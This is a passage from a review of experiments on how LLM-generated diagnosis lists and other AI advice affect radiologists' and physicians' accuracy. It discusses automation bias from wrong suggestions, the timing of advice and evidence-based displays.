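Much of the difference between trainees' and specialists' gains in top-three accuracy is a ceiling effect. Someone who is already right 83% of the time can gain at most 17 points. In the brain tumor study, the trainees gained twice as many points as the neuroradiologists, but the list removed half of the errors in both groups. In Schramm's study, it removed 26% of the neuroradiologists' errors and 34–37% of the trainees'. This difference is small, given that the neuroradiologists made only about 27 errors to begin with.

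In the tumor study, the list improved the accuracy of neuroradiologists' first choices by only two percentage points. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the small gain, because about 31% of their first choices were wrong without the list. Across their 254 answers, the list brought the right diagnosis into the top three about 24 more times but into first place only about 5 more times.

Specialists could produce this result just by copying the model's suggestions into second and third place. Song and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that LLMs can help keep readers from narrowing the possibilities too early. It might be, but a reader can add a diagnosis to the bottom of a list without reconsidering the one at the top. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test for anchoring or reduced exploration of other diagnoses.

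The trainees were right 58.8% of the time. If they had adopted the model's first choice in every case, they would have been right 50.4% of the time, so they must have recognized at least some of its good suggestions or improved in some other way between the two answers.

A simpler explanation for the specialists' small gain is that the model was worse than they were at picking the most likely tumor. Its first choice was right about half the time, while theirs was right more than two-thirds of the time. Such a model can remind a specialist of a disease, but its ranking is a poor reason to change a first choice. If this is the explanation, specialists should benefit more as models improve, and all of the models in these studies are already out of date. But a more accurate model may not be enough. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than most of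 the 227 radiologists, yet their average accuracy didn't improve.

Specialists may also be harder to persuade in general. This would protect them from bad suggestions, as a separate chest imaging study covered by AuntMinnie found, but could also make them dismiss good ones.

There is also little data on specialists. The four studies that included both junior and senior readers had 14 specialists in total, counting the three senior radiologists who worked from written reports. A true gain of a few points could easily go undetected in groups this small, so "no significant change" doesn't mean the lists had no effect.

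### The second look and the choice of cases

In Schramm's study and the brain tumor study, readers reconsidered a case they had just diagnosed, and in the chest study they returned to cases they had already read. None of the three appears to have had a control group that looked again without a list, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look rather than the suggestions.

A second look could even explain the difference between trainees and specialists, because trainees are less sure of their first answers and may revise more of them when given the chance. But it probably doesn't account for the whole 19-point gain among the neurology and neurosurgery trainees, because a reader who has never heard of a disease can't learn its name by looking at the scan again.

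The experiments by Kim and colleagues are better evidence that the suggestions themselves help, because no trainee read any case twice. They were also a harder test, since the comparison group could look things up. However, they included no specialists, and the trainees could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, which is more help than a fixed list provides.

All of the studies used cases that make a list look useful. Schramm's team chose complex scans and acknowledged that a list offers little in routine cases where a radiologist quickly reaches a confident diagnosis. Kim and colleagues excluded nine readings from their first study because the trainee already knew the answer. These exclusions make sense in a study of how well people look things up, but they also remove the cases in which a list could only do harm.

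Song and colleagues' brain tumor collection included every available case of some rare tumors from a ten-year period but no metastases, the most common brain tumors in adults. The readers and the models sometimes diagnosed a metastasis anyway. In a hospital, the readers would usually know whether the patient had cancer elsewhere, and knowing this would have prevented some of these errors without any list.

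Wang and colleagues used a more ordinary mix of diseases, including strokes and age-related changes, but they chose cases to balance the diseases rather than to match how common each one is. They also left out patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain, which is hard to avoid because readers' answers can't be scored without a known diagnosis. Yet a differential diagnosis matters most for these patients.

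Selecting hard cases probably exaggerates the benefit of a list most for specialists, because on fairly ordinary scans they make few errors that a list could correct. Beginners make many errors even on those scans.

### Lists for other physicians

Doctors outside radiology have used computer-generated lists of diagnoses for decades. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf tested two such systems at several sites in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999). They criticized most earlier studies for measuring the accuracy of the computer alone, without clinicians using it. Much of the research on LLMs in radiology still tests the model alone.

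The closest modern equivalent is McDuff and colleagues' *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), which later appeared in *Nature*. It tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case. One was randomly assigned to use search engines and standard medical resources, and the other to use the same resources plus an LLM that the researchers had adapted for diagnosis.

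Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top ten in 36.1% of cases without help, 44.4% with search and 51.7% with the LLM. Search alone produced about half of the improvement seen with the LLM, which is another reason to be wary of studies that compare a list only with no help. The researchers also rated the lists as more comprehensive when clinicians had used the LLM.

On its own, the LLM had the right diagnosis in its top ten in 59.1% of cases. The clinicians who used it could also list ten diagnoses, and they would have scored better by copying the LLM's list. Schramm's trainees, by contrast, roughly matched the models that were helping them. The tasks differ too much for a firm explanation, but clinicians working from a detailed written history may have been more willing to trust their own ideas than neurology trainees reading an unfamiliar scan.

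### The studies nobody has done

No published study appears to have given readers diagnoses that a system chose because they were less likely. The idea behind BRAINSTORM, which Tang and colleagues published more than three years ago, is therefore still untested on the people it was meant to help.

The results so far loosely fit the argument of Tang and colleagues, who expected a list of the most probable diseases to do little for a reader who had already thought of them. Specialists did gain little in their first choices. Ordinary lists do help beginners, perhaps because the second and third entries are as unexpected to them as a medium match from BRAINSTORM would be to a neuroradiologist. But the ceiling effect and the model's weaker ranking would also produce much the same results, so these studies can't show that less obvious suggestions would help specialists more.

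A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Specialists would diagnose a case and then be randomly assigned to see the most likely diagnoses, see less likely ones or just look at the images again. The researchers would count how often the first choice changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. To find out whether the suggestions do more good than harm in everyday work, they would also need many ordinary cases that the specialists normally get right.

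There also don't appear to be any prospective trials of diagnostic lists in radiology. In an editorial on Schramm's study, Alan McMillan of the University of Wisconsin called for trials at several hospitals to measure how AI assistance affects patients, workflow and the time to diagnosis, according to AuntMinnie. Wang and colleagues also want trials in live clinical settings before anyone considers using their system. The closest to a large controlled trial so far is an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, who randomly assigned radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three types of LLM output, including a differential diagnosis, and collected 2,020 assessments.

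## What readers do when the suggestion is wrong

A list of diagnoses can raise a reader's average accuracy and still cause new errors when it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists rejected most of an LLM's wrong diagnoses when it gave only one, but usually accepted a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list. This is the most direct evidence against showing readers a list, though it comes from very few cases. Other experiments have tested wrong advice given as a single answer or a mark on the image, and their results are mixed on whether experience protects the reader.

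### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

The researchers chose 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to four groups. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed in their own diagnosis instead of choosing from options, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

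The radiologists with the list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without help, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.0 to 9.0). The single answer added 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant either. Step-by-step reasoning added 12.2 points, 9.7 more than the list did, and both differences were significant.

The researchers also calculated adherence separately for right and wrong advice. For the list, they counted readers as following the advice if their diagnosis matched the first entry. The table gives ranges where the researchers also split the cases by whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

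| | Single answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy compared with no help | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Adherence when that diagnosis was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Adherence when that diagnosis was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

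The last row is the worrying one because most radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis as their own when it appeared at the top of the list. Most gave a different diagnosis when the wrong one appeared in either of the other formats.

### Does a list look complete?

Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others, as people did with the incomplete fault trees. They also think step-by-step reasoning lets readers check the logic and reject it if it is flawed. Both ideas are plausible, but the data support them less well than the table suggests.

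In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists who chose the first entry in those cases made a mistake that deference to the ranking explains better than an illusion of completeness. The illusion should make readers overlook diagnoses that are missing from the list. It may have played a part in the other four cases, where the right diagnosis was missing.

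Spitzer and colleagues also say that the list gave no explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but an example in their paper shows that GPT-4 wrote a short reason for every entry. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for years developed pain in it, and scans showed a mass there and more masses in her liver. She had a uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, but GPT-4's list did not include melanoma. GPT-4 put "metastatic carcinoma" first, called it the best fit, and explained why lymphoma, sarcoma, sarcoidosis and an inflammatory condition were each less likely.

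A list like this is an argument for its first entry, because it gives a reason to dismiss each of the other diagnoses. A devil's advocate would do the opposite. The four weak alternatives might also have made the first entry look stronger, as the extra ticket holders did in Windschitl and Chambers's raffle. Neither explanation requires readers to believe that the list is complete.

The eye case also shows that the formats differed in content. When GPT-4 had to reason step by step about the same woman, it concluded that she had metastatic melanoma of the eye. Across all 20 cases, a radiologist who always copied GPT-4's first diagnosis would have scored 65% with the list and 80% with step-by-step reasoning. That 15-point gap is larger than the 9.7-point gap between the two groups, so they could have used the advice in the same way and still differed this much in accuracy.

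Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical model that included whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the list. But they count a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it, unless they state otherwise. If they did so here, the model counted three lists with a wrong first entry as correct, and would have attributed some of the errors that followed to the list format.

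The researchers also compared the groups on only those cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the single answer and 77.6% without help. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list, which is good evidence that a correct list helps as much as a correct chain of reasoning.

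It provides almost no evidence about wrong lists, though. The percentages imply that only eight cases were left, and the advice was almost certainly right in nearly all of them, because readers who followed it were right 96% of the time. To find out whether a list makes people accept a wrong diagnosis, researchers would have to show the same wrong diagnosis alone to one group and at the top of a list to another. In this study, GPT-4 wrote each format separately and made different mistakes in each.

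The adherence figures therefore come from different errors in each format, with seven wrong diagnoses in the list format, five in the single-answer format and four in the step-by-step format. The 30 radiologists with the list gave 210 answers to their seven cases, but more readers can't make up for so few diagnoses. One or two very tempting mistakes among the seven could account for much of the difference. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the suggestion, and the figures include those mistakes.

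Still, the gap between roughly 30% and 63–80% is large, and the choice of cases is unlikely to explain all of it. The safest reading is that the first entry on a ranked list can mislead experienced radiologists, and that nobody yet knows how much of the effect comes from the list itself.

### Did the reasoning help readers catch mistakes?

The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot errors is even weaker. They followed 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when the model gave its reasoning and 25–31% when it gave little or none. Reasoning seems to protect against errors only when compared with the list.

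Faulty reasoning also doesn't seem to have discouraged readers from agreeing with GPT-4. When its diagnosis was right, 94.0% of the radiologists' answers matched it if the explanation was incorrect, compared with 90.8% if the explanation was correct. Perhaps they ignored the explanation and judged the diagnosis on its own merits, which served them well in these cases. If so, the reasoning can't have worked in the way the researchers propose.

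A simpler explanation fits the results. GPT-4 was most accurate with step-by-step prompting, one of the three formats, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept a correct diagnosis when it came with an argument. They got more answers right but were no better at spotting wrong suggestions.

The researchers also used an old model, a February 2024 version of GPT-4. A current model would probably put the wrong diagnosis first less often, and Spitzer and colleagues accept that lists may suit more accurate models. Fewer wrong lists would mean fewer errors, as long as readers didn't trust the lists more as a result.

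GPT-4's list contained the five diagnoses it ranked most likely, so the experiment didn't test the less likely diagnoses that BRAINSTORM produces. A reader can reasonably take the top entry of an ordinary list as the system's answer, whereas a list labelled "less likely" gives the reader no such answer to copy. But its suggestions are wrong for most patients by design, so a reader who adopted even a few percent of them could easily exceed the 1.25% break-even rate in the earlier example of routine work.

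### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists correct or incorrect explanations. Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul instead studied the quality of the explanations, in the chest imaging study that used a more accurate and a less accurate model. (This is not the brain tumor study by Song, Baek and colleagues.) According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the ten readers first interpreted the 100 cases alone, then saw suggestions with the rationale from one of the two models, chosen at random. They chose their answers from a set of diagnoses.

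The accurate model, GPT-5, worked from a radiologist's description and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%. The models made enough mistakes that the researchers didn't have to invent wrong suggestions.

AuntMinnie reports that readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion if it came with a better rationale (odds ratio 1.71). Better rationales also made them less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79). In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump on the front of her chest. It was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura, the lining of the lung, but the model suggested a synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

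To illustrate the odds ratios for better rationales, suppose readers normally accept 30% of wrong suggestions and reject 20% of right ones. With better rationales, they would accept about 42% of the wrong ones and reject about 16% of the right ones. The table applies these rates to 100 suggestions from each model.

| | Model right in 76 cases | Model right in 27 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer right suggestions rejected | 2.7 | 0.9 |
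| More wrong suggestions accepted | 3.0 | 9.0 |

For the better model, the two effects roughly cancel out. For the worse one, a more convincing rationale mainly leads readers to accept more of its mistakes. A convincing rationale therefore helps only when the model is usually right. The starting percentages are invented, and a wrong suggestion that a reader accepts doesn't always replace a right answer, but neither of these affects the pattern much.

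The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the quality of the rationale may not be the whole cause. A wrong diagnosis that nearly fits the images is easier to argue for than an absurd one, and readers would be more likely to accept it even without a rationale.

Experts were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). In the same invented example, expertise would lower the 30% to about 19%. Readers were also less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they were more confident in their own diagnosis, but this effect was smaller (odds ratio 0.80). Readers tended to use the model's advice better when the model was more confident, which makes sense if its confidence is related to its accuracy. The model's confidence influenced experts less.

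### When the only suggestion is wrong

Most experiments on wrong advice give the reader a single answer, so they show how strongly one suggestion can influence a radiologist but not what effect a list has.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

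| Experience | Right category after right advice | Right category after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are among the largest effects in the literature. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from wrong advice lowering accuracy. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 55% of the time alone, for example, right advice raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 35. The mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder to classify.

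An experiment with chest X-rays avoided the second problem by giving some readers correct advice and others wrong advice on each image. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight X-rays with a simulated AI assistant that gave each physician six correct suggestions and two wrong ones (*Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, Applied Radiology, 2024). For one patient with a collapsed right lung, 153 of 158 physicians were correct when the AI named the collapse, but only 15 of 57 were when it suggested pneumonia.

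The researchers also compared local explanations, which drew a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis, with global explanations, which showed a typical image of the same disease from another patient.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% correct | 23.6% correct |
| Example from another patient | 85.3% correct | 26.1% correct |

The boxes made correct advice more useful. They made no clear difference to accuracy when the advice was wrong, partly because the experiment included too few wrong suggestions to detect a small difference. But physicians agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. They also didn't rate one type of explanation as more useful than the other, so they probably didn't notice how the boxes affected them.

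This fits what Song and colleagues found with written rationales. An explanation seems to make people more willing to accept a suggestion whether or not it is right, so the benefit depends on how often the suggestions are right. Matching the scan to another patient's image may take more effort, which would explain why the physicians in that group accepted fewer of the right suggestions.

### When a false alarm becomes another scan

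*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is by the same Munich group that compared a chatbot with internet search. Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial program that looks for aneurysms and once without. On ten of the scans, the program had made a real mistake, marking something harmless such as a loop in a normal artery.

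The three inexperienced readers had less than a year of experience in neuroradiology. Without the software, they rated 19 of their 30 readings of the falsely marked spots as certainly not an aneurysm. With it, they gave that rating only 7 times and recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30, up from 9. The software affected the three board-certified radiologists less. They gave that rating 18 times without it and 14 times with it. The three most experienced neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without the software, and recommended slightly fewer MRI scans with it (6, down from 8).

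The software also helped beginners, who found only 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A missed aneurysm can bleed and kill, so finding more of them may justify a few unnecessary scans. The study was too small to estimate how often the software would prevent a missed aneurysm or lead to an unnecessary scan in practice, and half of the scans had a false mark, far more than usual.

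Two of the radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up on a marked spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said the doctors who request scans also become uneasy when they learn about a positive AI result.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, looked for a similar split between diagnosis and action. They gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara 15 written breast cases invented by ChatGPT. For each case, half of the residents saw a suitable estimate of the cancer risk and the other half saw a misleading one, which differed from the suitable one by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and chose a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later.

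| | Suitable estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right category, all residents | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Right next step, all residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Right next step, years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Right next step, years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The result for choice of next step fell by 16.7 points, which was statistically significant, and the result for category fell by 10.7 points, which was not. This difference in significance doesn't prove that the two effects differ, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

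Dusunceli Atman and colleagues offer more direct evidence, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that when residents chose the right category despite a misleading estimate, they still followed the estimate to the wrong next step 19.4% of the time. They report the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right next step, in only 4.3% of evaluations. Yet after misleading estimates, residents chose the right next step 101 times and the right category only 93 times, so there must have been eight more cases of a right next step with a wrong category than of the reverse.

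The study does support a simpler concern, that wrong advice can change the care a patient would receive. For patients with cancer, a misleadingly low estimate cut the share of junior residents who chose the right next step from 92% to 48%. In the aneurysm study, wrong advice pushed readers toward too many scans instead of too few.

### Does experience protect the reader?

In all of these experiments, readers did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, or moved toward the wrong answer. The experiments' results conflict on how much experience prevents this. In Dratsch's study, the very experienced radiologists classified fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after wrong advice. In the Ankara study, badly wrong estimates had almost no effect on residents in their fourth and fifth years. It would be surprising if a few years of training protected readers better than a whole career.

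The tasks probably explain most of the difference. The Ankara residents read a clear written description of each breast, and the misleading estimates were often absurd. On a scale from 1 to 5, senior residents' median confidence in those estimates was 1, while junior residents' was 3. It is much harder to be certain of the BI-RADS category of a real mammogram. A radiologist who is unsure which of two neighboring categories is correct has little reason to reject a system that has just been right ten times in a row.

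The aneurysm study suggests the same thing. A neuroradiologist who can recognize a normal loop in an artery doesn't have to decide how far to trust the software, but might have to with more difficult images. Three very experienced readers are also too few to show that wrong suggestions don't affect specialists in general.

Experience may therefore protect people mainly when it lets them see for themselves that the advice is wrong. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had practiced for years, but the 20 cases covered many parts of the body and some rare diseases. The differences between formats were broadly the same for radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience. Specialists working on cases from their own field gained 13.0 points from step-by-step reasoning and 3.7 points, which was not significant, from the list. The researchers didn't report whether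 those specialists were better at rejecting wrong lists, which would have been more informative.

This would also explain why Song and colleagues found such a strong effect of expertise. Knowing the relevant type of imaging helps a reader judge the argument as well as the diagnosis. But expertise only reduces the risk of being misled, and the specialists in Schramm's study of brain MRI scans gained little even from good lists. A system that only specialists could use safely would therefore be of little use.

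General training in AI may not protect readers from wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who received LLM suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions didn't contain the errors. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. The problem may have more to do with how people use advice they can't easily check than with computers.

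### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study in a small experiment. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in their main set, Prinster and colleagues 25%, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues half. Kim and colleagues chose scans so that half had a false mark. Sánchez points out that the error rate in the mammography study was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

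An experiment exaggerates the total harm if its advice is wrong more often than a real system's. If wrong advice makes readers abandon a right answer half of the time, they lose 15 right answers per 100 cases when 30% of the advice is wrong, but only 2.5 when 5% is wrong. Such an experiment can estimate how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, but not how many patients wrong suggestions would affect.

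Even a single error may affect readers differently in practice, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Readers who see a mistake in every third case may become suspicious and check everything. In a hospital where the software is nearly always right, they may check less, which is one possible reason radiologists came to reject fewer AI alerts for blood clots. A rare mistake could then be more likely to get through. But real mistakes have consequences, which should make people more careful.

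How readers respond also depends on which errors researchers choose. A risk estimate that is 80 points off is easier to reject than most mistakes a good system would make, though an error designed to be tempting may be harder to reject. Spitzer and colleagues and Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using the models' own mistakes, a strength of both studies, although some of those mistakes came from models that are now out of date.

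Software that looks for rare diseases also gives frequent false alarms outside the laboratory. Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% for aneurysm software, and estimate that about 2% of people have an aneurysm. Among 1,000 people, the software would correctly mark about 18 of the 20 who have one and wrongly mark about 162 of the 980 who don't, so nine out of ten patients with a mark would have no aneurysm. A radiologist would soon learn to expect false marks. The readers in the experiment had less chance to learn this, because they had seen five examples beforehand and the marks were right in all of them.

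## When and how to show an alternative

Every system makes some wrong suggestions, but its designers can choose in which cases to show suggestions, when the reader sees them and what comes with them. Researchers have tested several of these choices, though mostly on family doctors, surgeons or people with no medical training.

### Before or after the reader's own diagnosis

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, compared suggestions at the start and at the end of a consultation. In an online study, 297 British family doctors questioned and diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. One group got no suggestions, another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and a third gave a diagnosis first and then saw the diseases that their questions had not ruled out. The early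 lists had 17 diseases on average, in random order, and always included the right one.

Working alone, the doctors were right in 63% of cases, compared with 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the improvement with the early list was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against late lists than it seems, because the two lists' results differ by only four percentage points and the confidence intervals overlap.

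The group then built an early list into a real patient-record system, which 34 family doctors used with actors playing the patients. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, report that accuracy was 49.5% without the list and 58.3% with it. Consultations took about 40 seconds longer with the list, but that difference could be due to chance. The session with the list always came second, so doctors had more practice by then. The researchers ruled out practice as an explanation because accuracy didn't rise significantly from case to case within either session. But their estimates did point upward, with the odds of a correct diagnosis growing by about 10% per case in the first session. If that trend was real and continued, practice could explain the whole improvement.

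*Who Goes First?* tested the timing of AI results with veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's results.

When the AI marked a finding as present, readers who saw its results from the start agreed 71% of the time, and readers who answered before seeing them agreed 65% of the time. Those who answered first later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. The table shows accuracy for the findings on which radiologists usually agree.

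| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| AI shown after the reader's own answer | 94% | 66% |

Early advice seems to have helped a little when it was right and hurt a little when it was wrong, although differences this small could be chance with 19 readers. Across all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate (91% and 90%), and the AI alone was more accurate than either (94%). Readers agreed more often with early advice, but this difference almost disappeared for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the readers checked those more carefully themselves.

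Second opinions had much more influence in a trial of an LLM. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave written cases to 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. One group saw an analysis by a customized GPT-4 before writing their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then gave the model their answers. The model could also list where its analysis and the doctor's disagreed and comment on each diagnosis.

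Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before making their own diagnosis scored 85% on a scale that covered their reasoning as well as their diagnosis. Those who made their own diagnosis first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better, which was significant. In the other group, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

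These doctors may have been more willing to revise because they were shown where their answers differed from the model's and had to decide explicitly whether to keep them. The veterinary radiologists had 33 yes-or-no answers to reconsider for every image. The doctors had also volunteered for a study of AI, so they may have been unusually open to its advice.

The model was less independent when it was given the doctor's diagnoses before making its own list. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, but only 3% of the time when it wasn't. Lopez and colleagues found the same weakness, and their remedy also works here, because a system can produce its suggestions before it receives the doctor's diagnoses and display them afterwards.

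### What early and late advice do to the reader

Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and these influence which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. Kostopoulou and her co-authors wanted to use an early list of diagnoses to add to those first ideas before doctors began testing them. The list didn't lead doctors to ask more questions or take longer, so if it changed their search for information at all, it must have changed which questions they asked.

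Early advice risks becoming the reader's first impression. Late advice lets the reader form an independent opinion first, as Sorantin and colleagues recommend, but it arrives when the reader considers the case finished. Reopening the case takes effort, and people dislike reversing a decision. *Who Goes First?* cites research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than keeping it, even though reversals led to better results.

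The form of the advice probably matters as much as its timing. A veterinary radiologist who sees "present" beside a finding can copy that answer, while a family doctor shown 17 diseases in random order has no answer to copy. A radiology system could therefore show a broad, unranked list based on the reason for the scan, and hold back anything more specific until the radiologist has recorded a diagnosis. This combination appears to be untested. It might help radiologists less than family doctors, because a radiologist has all the images from the start and doesn't have to decide what to ask.

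Having radiologists look first without AI is at least practical on a large scale. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish mammography trial in which radiologists read each examination without the AI's marks and then with them. The AI-supported group found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by almost half. But the AI also selected which mammograms needed two readers, and the trial didn't compare different reading orders, so it's unclear how much the order contributed.

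### Evidence without an answer

A system can also leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each possibility the user is considering and lets the user decide. Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it, and Miller argues that this makes people fixate on that answer.

One way to calculate such evidence is to take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

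weight of evidence = log( P(sign | disease) / P(sign | other diseases) )

In the earlier invented example of a brain mass, 90% of abscesses and 10% of the other diseases showed restricted diffusion. The ratio is 9, so the sign has a weight of +2.2 for an abscess, and its absence has a weight of −2.2. If the signs are independent, the system can add their weights. The display would list restricted diffusion as evidence for an abscess and against a glioma, and the radiologist could ignore it if the bright area on the scan looked like an artifact.

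Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Towards the New XAI* on 302 people without specialist knowledge. Each person judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, with help from a model that was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence for and against each of the three price levels.

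| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Seeing the evidence on every option made people much less likely to follow the model's mistakes and somewhat more likely to reject its correct answers. Those who saw it took about as long as the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

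Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing the answer, the evaluative display lowered agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 points and with right ones by 6.6. If the model were right more than about 76% of the time, the display would lower accuracy even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had chosen the right one. This assumes that people would treat a better model the same way, and they might not. But a display that makes people more skeptical clearly helps less when the system is rarely wrong.

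Evidence can also mislead. For one house, the evidence for the wrong price was so strong that everyone who saw it chose that price. Removing the recommendation doesn't help much if the evidence strongly favors one answer.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the method to images, showing evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses. For radiology, the main obstacle may be time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, whereas radiologists make dozens of important decisions a day.

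### Arguing for a rival diagnosis

Some systems show evidence for two opposing diagnoses. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopedists to look for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. After each diagnosis, the system showed them two similar past cases that supported their diagnosis and one with the opposite diagnosis. The system did not give a diagnosis of its own.

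Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be chance. The orthopedists changed only 16 of 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 of their errors (18%) and abandoning 5 of their right answers (2.2%). At those rates, the system would lower the accuracy of anyone who was already right more than about 89% of the time. The study also had no control group that looked again without the system. None of the six trainees became more accurate, yet they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

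In a later experiment, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 16 spine surgeons and radiologists made a diagnosis and then saw activation maps for opposing diagnoses. These maps highlight the parts of an image that count toward a diagnosis. Experienced readers became significantly more accurate on complex cases, but less experienced readers benefited less, perhaps because comparing arguments for two diagnoses was too demanding. The result needs repeating because it comes from a subgroup of a small study and only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045). If it holds up, showing opposing arguments would be unusual in helping experienced readers more than less experienced ones.

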